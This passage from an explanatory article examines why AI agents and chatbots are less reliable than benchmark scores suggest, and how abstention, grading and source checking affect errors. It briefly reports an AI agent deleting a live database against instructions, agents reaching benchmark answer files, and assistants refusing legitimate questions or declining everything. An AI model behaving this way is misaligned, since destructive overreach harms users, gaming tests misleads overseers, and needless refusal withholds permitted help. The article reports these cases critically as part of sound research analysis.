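In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they could be wrong about how much this gap matters. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, though they made it before running the experiments. Reliability might also stop mattering if accuracy gets high enough. They think that would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it.

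The third possibility is that reliability is improving quickly enough, even if accuracy is improving faster. If reliability scores kept rising at the same rate, they would reach 100% in about three years. The researchers reject that forecast because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Experience in other kinds of engineering makes their expectation plausible, but about two years of results isn't enough to tell which pattern agents will follow.

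How much the gap matters also depends on who checks the work. A person who reads every email before sending it can use an assistant that fails unpredictably on one draft in ten, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds overnight can't, unless something else catches the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point to real failures of this kind, including one in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that their measures could have given early warning. That seems likely for some of the failures, but they matched the failures to their measures after the incidents and hadn't tested those systems beforehand.

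Kahn cites a study of three medical AI tools used in sequence as another example of how errors can add up. The tools were 90% accurate at reading mammograms, 85% at transcribing the doctor's examination and 97% at diagnosis, and together they scored 74%. That is the product of the three accuracies, so it may have been calculated from them rather than measured by counting misdiagnosed patients. Some transcription errors wouldn't affect the diagnosis, so the real accuracy could be higher.

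### When the test creates the gap

Some apparent gaps between a score and real performance come from mistakes in the test, and Rabanser and colleagues found several in their own work. In the first version of their study, an error in the consistency formula gave a score of 0 to any task that didn't have the same outcome on every run, which made agents look less consistent than they were. An agent that succeeded on four runs out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The first published scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30% to 75%, while the tracker's corrected scores range from 55% to 87%. The two sets cover different models, so the correction may not explain the whole increase.

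The researchers also found that agents could access the answers to GAIA, the general benchmark. A file with the correct answer was in a folder the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. Using these answers would have made agents look more accurate than they were. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version and still found that reliability lagged behind accuracy, which makes the finding more convincing.

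A test can also make a model look worse than it is. The same Princeton group runs *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents that includes CORE-Bench, a test in which agents try to reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when the researchers ran it with Anthropic's Claude Code software instead of their own, especially after they fixed some grading errors by hand. They then declared the test solved. The model hadn't changed, so the earlier score had also depended on the software and the grading. Anyone choosing a product should therefore look for tests that include the software around the model.

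The standard for success can make an even larger difference. HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether a client would pay for an agent's work. The best agent in mid-2026, running on Claude Opus 4.6, passed 4.17% of the time. One interviewee gave the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would buy.

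By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported on MIT researchers who counted work as successful if it was "minimally sufficient". They estimated that AI's success rate on the tasks they studied was rising by up to 11 percentage points a year, and that most models would manage 80% to 95% of text-based tasks by 2029. These results are compatible because the tasks differ and much of the work that meets a minimum standard wouldn't satisfy a paying client. The MIT researchers warn that widespread automation may be some way off in fields that can't tolerate many errors.

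### Error rates from real conversations

Developers can best measure ordinary use because they have the conversations. But a failure rate from real conversations is useful only if it measures the right kind of failure. For example, OpenAI used prompts from ChatGPT users to test safe-completion training, but the model that did most of the grading checked whether answers could help someone do harm, not whether they were true.

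Automatic grading lets developers check thousands of conversations, but grading mistakes can distort comparisons between models. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error. The grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the sound answers, so the developer reports an error rate of about 6.9%. If a new model halves the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only to about 4.9%, a drop of 28%.

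A grader can also make a product look better than it is. If it has learned the same falsehood as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer as correct, and collecting more conversations won't correct the error. Developers can reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of the grades, including answers that the grader passed, and publishing how often the people and the grader disagreed.

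Surveys can show whether users notice a problem, but not how often it occurs. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. That category included made-up facts, other inaccuracies and the effort of checking answers, which takes users time even if they catch every error.

### The model, the user or the test

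The studies differ too much to combine their numbers into a single measure of progress, but we can compare the kinds of gap they found.

| Study | What the test score suggested | What other conditions showed | Models | Has the gap narrowed? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Models name a relevant condition in 95% of cases | People using them do so in under 35% | Three from 2024 | Unknown, because the trial covers one set of models | Model and user together |
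| *BMJ Open* audit (HealthDay) | No benchmark for comparison | 49.6% of answers to misleading questions had problems | Five versions from 2022 to 2024 | Unknown, because the audit had one round | Model, with questions chosen to expose errors |
| Rabanser and colleagues | The best agent completes 80% of tasks | Its results vary between runs, and its confidence rarely identifies failures | 15 from early 2024 to mid-2026 | No, because accuracy has risen faster than reliability | Model and agent software |
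| CORE-Bench (Princeton University) | Claude Opus 4.5 did worse with the testers' own software | It did far better with Claude Code and corrected grading | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, after changes to the test | Test |

The medical trial is the hardest to classify, because the user and the chatbot can both be responsible for the same failure. A patient may forget to mention a stiff neck, but a good doctor would ask about it. Asking questions before answering would make a chatbot less responsive, but it could help. In 9 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user gave incomplete information in the first message and never mentioned any further symptoms, so a well-chosen question might have been the chatbot's only way to get the missing facts.

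## Can a product answer readily and still be reliable?

Asking the user a well-chosen question can avoid a wrong answer and still give the user something. A developer can also train the model to say when it doesn't know, add a program that holds back its weakest answers, or check a draft against its sources before the user sees it. In experiments, some of these methods cut errors while the system answered at least as many questions as before. Others cut errors mainly because the system answered fewer questions. Displaying the model's confidence led some people to check its answers less, and so did asking the user questions first.

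### Rewarding "I don't know"

During reinforcement learning, a developer can give each response one of three rewards: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, or 2*p* − 1. This is more than *r* when

*p* > (1 + *r*)/2

This is Chow's rule turned into a training signal. With *r* at 0, the model should learn to answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 65% when *r* is 0.3 and falls to 25% when *r* is −0.5.

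In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried these values on two small models, IBM's Granite (2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 billion). They used four-option questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3: right / wrong / declined |
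|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

With *r* at −0.5, neither model ever declined to answer, as the formula predicts. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it scores the same on average as "I don't know".

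Higher rewards made both models more cautious, but also led them to give fewer right answers. Before any training, Qwen3 got 65% right and 27% wrong when it had the extra option. Training at *r* = 0.3 reduced both right and wrong answers by about 17 per hundred questions, which helps only people who lose more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one. Training at *r* = 0 removed ten right answers and almost no wrong ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

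The method did worse on maths problems that weren't multiple choice. Granite almost never answered these with "I don't know", so the training had nothing to reward, and the model still declined 0% of them afterwards. Jha and colleagues then taught it to decline by replacing a random 30% of the answers in a set of medical examples with "I don't know". After further training on the maths problems, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They point out that this halved the original model's wrong answers. But the version that never declined had improved to 66% right and 34% wrong, so an answer from it was also more likely to be right than one from the version taught to decline.

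### How a model learns to decline everything

Granite ended up declining every medical question, a failure that would make a product useless. The scoring helps explain why. The original Granite got about 47% right and 53% wrong, so answering everything would have scored about −0.06 points per question, while declining everything scored 0.3. Answering only the questions it was likely to get right would have scored more, but if it couldn't identify those questions, its best option was to decline them all. Qwen3 originally got 67.5% right, so answering everything would have scored 0.35, slightly more than declining everything.

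Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a theorem about this kind of collapse. It applies when declining to answer earns a reward of 0 and the model's average reward starts below 0, so that declining more often is a quick way to raise the average. As the model stops answering, it has fewer right answers to learn from, and the penalty that normally keeps it close to its original behaviour also weakens. Developers already record the average reward during training, so they can at least see when a run starts below 0.

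Changing the rewards can also have too little effect. Terven and colleagues explain that many training methods compare several attempts at the same question and reward each one relative to the others. If the model answers in every attempt, a stricter confidence target lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and the comparison cancels out the change. The target only matters when the model declines to answer in some of the attempts. This could help explain why the researchers' own reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results, though they didn't test this.

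*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found a similar lack of control in TruthRL, an established training method with the same three kinds of reward. The researchers trained separate versions with *r*, the reward for declining, set at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should have moved the threshold from 25% to 75%. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, it rose from 38% to 46% as *r* increased, when it should have fallen.

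### Better answers or better judgement?

A model trained to abstain can make fewer errors because it answers better or because it chooses better which answers to withhold. The same paper separates these effects by comparing systems at equal coverage:

errors left = original errors − net errors corrected − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it has to decline 30. If 24 of those 30 would have been wrong, 16 errors remain among the 70 answers, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects four more errors than it introduces, 12 remain and the rate falls to 17%.

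On average, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree in meaning did just as well, at 84.6%, without any retraining. A cruder check based on word probabilities reached 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which suggests that developers can get most of the benefit without training a model to abstain.

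The researchers therefore trained models only to answer accurately and used a separate check to decide when to decline. They tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They compared the trained models with the originals, using the same checks, when both answered the same share of questions. Accuracy training lowered the error rate among answers in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average.

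The best version used a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Its error rate among answers averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's. This lead came entirely from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points. TruthRL was very slightly ahead on the other two models, so the probe's main advantage there was that a developer can change its threshold at any time, while TruthRL has to be retrained.

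Sampling several answers multiplies the computation for every question, while a probe adds little once the developer has collected answers marked right or wrong and fitted the probe to them. Accuracy training often weakened the model's confidence signals, so the developer has to refit the probe after each round of training. With either method, the system has to generate an answer before it can withhold it.

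Terven and colleagues' learned selector works in a similar way, and each training run took about 38 minutes on one machine, compared with about two hours for each reinforcement-learning run. The selector was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. When they required at least 85% confidence, 11.3% of the answers it released were marked wrong on TriviaQA, the set it was trained on, compared with 33.8% on NQ-Open. The automatic grading marked some correct answers wrong because of unexpected wording, but a developer should still recalibrate such a selector on the questions users ask.

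### Saying what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) studied questions that are clear but can't be answered from the information given, such as one that asks for the value of *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. They rewarded a small Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, for declining such questions and naming what was missing. "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a second model judged the explanation correct.

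On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. If the model could tell that a question had an answer, guessing at an unfamiliar fact therefore always earned more than declining. The training teaches a model to recognise faulty questions, which is a different skill from recognising gaps in its own knowledge.

On the researchers' test of about 2,900 questions, the model went from declining 9.4% of unanswerable questions to declining 68.1%, and it correctly named the problem in 55.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52.2% of the unanswerable questions and named the problem in 46.5%.

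Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, but another of their results shows a drop. When they left unanswerable questions out of training, the model got 67.5% of the answerable ones right and needlessly declined only 0.5%. The full version needlessly declined 20.4%. It gave about 10 fewer right answers and about 10 fewer wrong ones per hundred answerable questions, and about 64 fewer wrong answers per hundred unanswerable ones. This tradeoff looks good for a product that gets many incomplete questions, but much less so for a trivia app.

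Removing the penalty for needless "I don't know" responses raised that figure from 20.4% to 36.2%. A simpler alternative was to put five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of problems correctly named from 30.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.1 points.

### Partial and dated answers

People who ask about the news need more than an admission of ignorance. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the EBU published with their study of news answers, names four requirements for a good response:

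- Its facts and quotations are accurate.
- It gives the necessary context, including how certain each statement is.
- It separates fact from opinion.
- It gives appropriate sources that support its key claims and that readers can check.

The toolkit also counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure. Copilot, for instance, refused to answer a question from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about a doctor accused of abusing patients, though the case was among the biggest stories in Norway.

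A product can give a partial answer when it isn't confident enough to give a full one. Suppose a model is 50% sure that a bridge opened in 1932 but 90% sure that it opened in the 1930s. If the product requires 75% confidence, it can give the decade but not the year. This lets it answer more questions without lowering the threshold, but the answers are less precise, and a user who needs the exact year still has to look it up.

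One of the toolkit's examples shows how a partial answer can go wrong by saying too much. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian site 1tv.ge about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he hadn't. Finding nothing was a usable partial answer, but Perplexity wrongly treated the lack of coverage as a denial.

Giving a source's date helps when the information might be old. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC page from 2006. If it had written "In 2006, the BBC reported that a trial was under way", the sentence would have been true, and readers would have seen at once that the information was too old to be useful. Copilot also wrote that Sweden hadn't yet joined NATO, citing an article from 2023. Adding the date takes a few words and doesn't require a better model, though the toolkit doesn't measure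 how often readers would notice it.

### Do people heed stated confidence?

A product can also give its best answer and say how sure it is. This only prevents harm if the stated confidence is informative and people act on it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could also open links or search the web.

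One group saw no indication of the model's uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the words the model was least sure of. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, while the single score made no clear difference. People who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the first group, and also ran fewer web searches.

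None of the formats improved people's accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The scores are a likely reason, because language models are often overconfident about wrong answers and the researchers deliberately didn't select for good scores. The experiment therefore tested realistic uncertainty displays, so it doesn't show that people would ignore accurate ones.

The wording of a hedge also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Hedges that users ignore only make answers longer, so developers should test how users respond to them.

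### The cost of clarifying questions

Asking for missing facts can prevent errors that confidence scoring would not fix, as with the dog of unknown weight. But it also changes how people treat the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people plan everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. Half answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which each broke a stated requirement.

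People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the recommendation, 55 seconds instead of 81, and accepted 52% of faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted more of the correct ones too, 76% compared with 61%, so they made fewer needless revisions.

The false reassurance was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. A faulty recommendation matched that preference but would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of the recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error concerned a topic the assistant hadn't raised.

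If people let through 52% of faulty answers instead of 39%, the questions have to prevent about a quarter of faulty answers for users to break even. That seems achievable when an essential fact is missing, as it often was in the medical conversations that Bean and colleagues studied. It is much less likely when the assistant asks only about taste. Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of errors in advance, so their experiment measures the harm from reduced checking but not how many errors good questions might prevent.

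### Choosing sources and checking claims

Products that search the web can reduce errors before and after the model writes its answer. Before the model writes, a ranking step scores the pages the search returns and passes only the best to the model. The toolkit's examples show that a publisher's reputation isn't enough to judge a page by, because the 2006 page about the vaccine trial came from the BBC. In other answers, Perplexity cited a Dutch satirical site as a factual source and Gemini cited a link to another Gemini response.

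A good ranking of sources must also account for the date, the type of page and whether the source has a stake in the subject. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. An evaluator complained that the answer left out the constitutional changes that had kept him in power. The best source can also depend on the reader. According to the toolkit, an NHS page on bird flu symptoms is better for a British audience than the American pages Gemini mostly used.

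Search problems caused about 8.5 of the 11.9 errors per hundred questions in Suzgun and colleagues' news test. If better ranking prevented half of these, the total would fall below 8. Half may be optimistic, because the agents that Pagadala and colleagues tested often failed to open a decisive page even when it was at the top of the results. Strict ranking also reduces coverage when no good page exists yet, as in the first hours of a breaking story.

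After the model writes a draft, a second program can split it into claims, compare each one with the cited page, and remove or rewrite those without support. Xu and colleagues found no support for 11% of the claims in Google's summaries. Suppose a checker catches 80% of such claims and wrongly removes 5% of the supported ones. It would remove about 13 of every hundred claims, including four or five supported ones, and the share without support would fall from 11% to about 2.5%. But removing a claim can also do harm if the sentence contained a warning or an exception.

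A checker would probably have caught ChatGPT's error about the pope, because the page ChatGPT cited correctly named Leo XIV. But the checker would have passed the claim about Sweden and NATO, because the old article supported it. Claim checking therefore works best after a ranking step that removes outdated pages. Checking the whole answer before displaying it also causes a delay, because the product can't show the first sentence until it has written and checked the last.

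### Spending time where errors cost most

Few products have time to run every check on every question. A router that sends hard questions to a slower model saves time, but the harm an error would do matters as well as difficulty. Suppose a ten-second check halves the chance of an error. On quiz questions that the model gets wrong 40% of the time, the check prevents 20 errors per hundred questions. On questions about drug doses that the model gets wrong 2% of the time, it prevents one. If a wrong dose does more than 20 times as much harm as a wrong quiz answer, the developer should prioritize checking the dose questions, which a router based only on difficulty would skip.

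If the product runs this check on one question in five, the average wait rises by only two seconds and most users don't notice. The product also has to use the extra time for something useful. For a question about last night's news, that means a search rather than more reasoning.

### Shifting the curve or moving along it

Jha and colleagues didn't compare models at equal coverage, so their results can't show whether a higher reward for "I don't know" shifts the risk-coverage curve. Randomly withholding the original Qwen3's answers until it answered 58% of the questions would leave about 19 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with about 10 for the version with *r* at 0.3. Training clearly worked better than random withholding, but a simple confidence threshold on the original model might have worked as well.

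| Method | Effect on the curve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reward for "I don't know" | May only move along it | Lost right answers, and sometimes total silence |
| Accuracy training with a separate check | Shifts it, by 3.55 points on average | Retraining and a scoring step |
| Learned selector (Terven and colleagues) | Shifts it on familiar questions | Marked answers for training, and poor transfer |
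| Training to name missing facts (Liang and colleagues) | Shifts it for unanswerable questions | More needless "I don't know" responses |
| Partial and dated answers | Shift it if the weaker claim is still useful | Precision |
| Displayed confidence | Doesn't change it | Less checking with some formats |
| Clarifying questions | Shift it if they supply an essential fact | The user's time, and less checking |
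| Source ranking and claim checking | Shift it if they sort good from bad accurately | Delay, and some lost sound answers or claims |
| Extra time on selected questions | Shifts it if the time goes to a useful step | Delay on those questions |

A developer can use a shift in the curve to make fewer errors or to answer more questions. Terven and colleagues' selector did both on TriviaQA, at different confidence thresholds. At 65%, it answered about 41% of the questions, almost the same share as the older check, but 16.2% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the older check's. At 85%, the older check answered only two of the 2,000 questions, both correctly, while the selector answered 20.9% and got about one in nine of those wrong.
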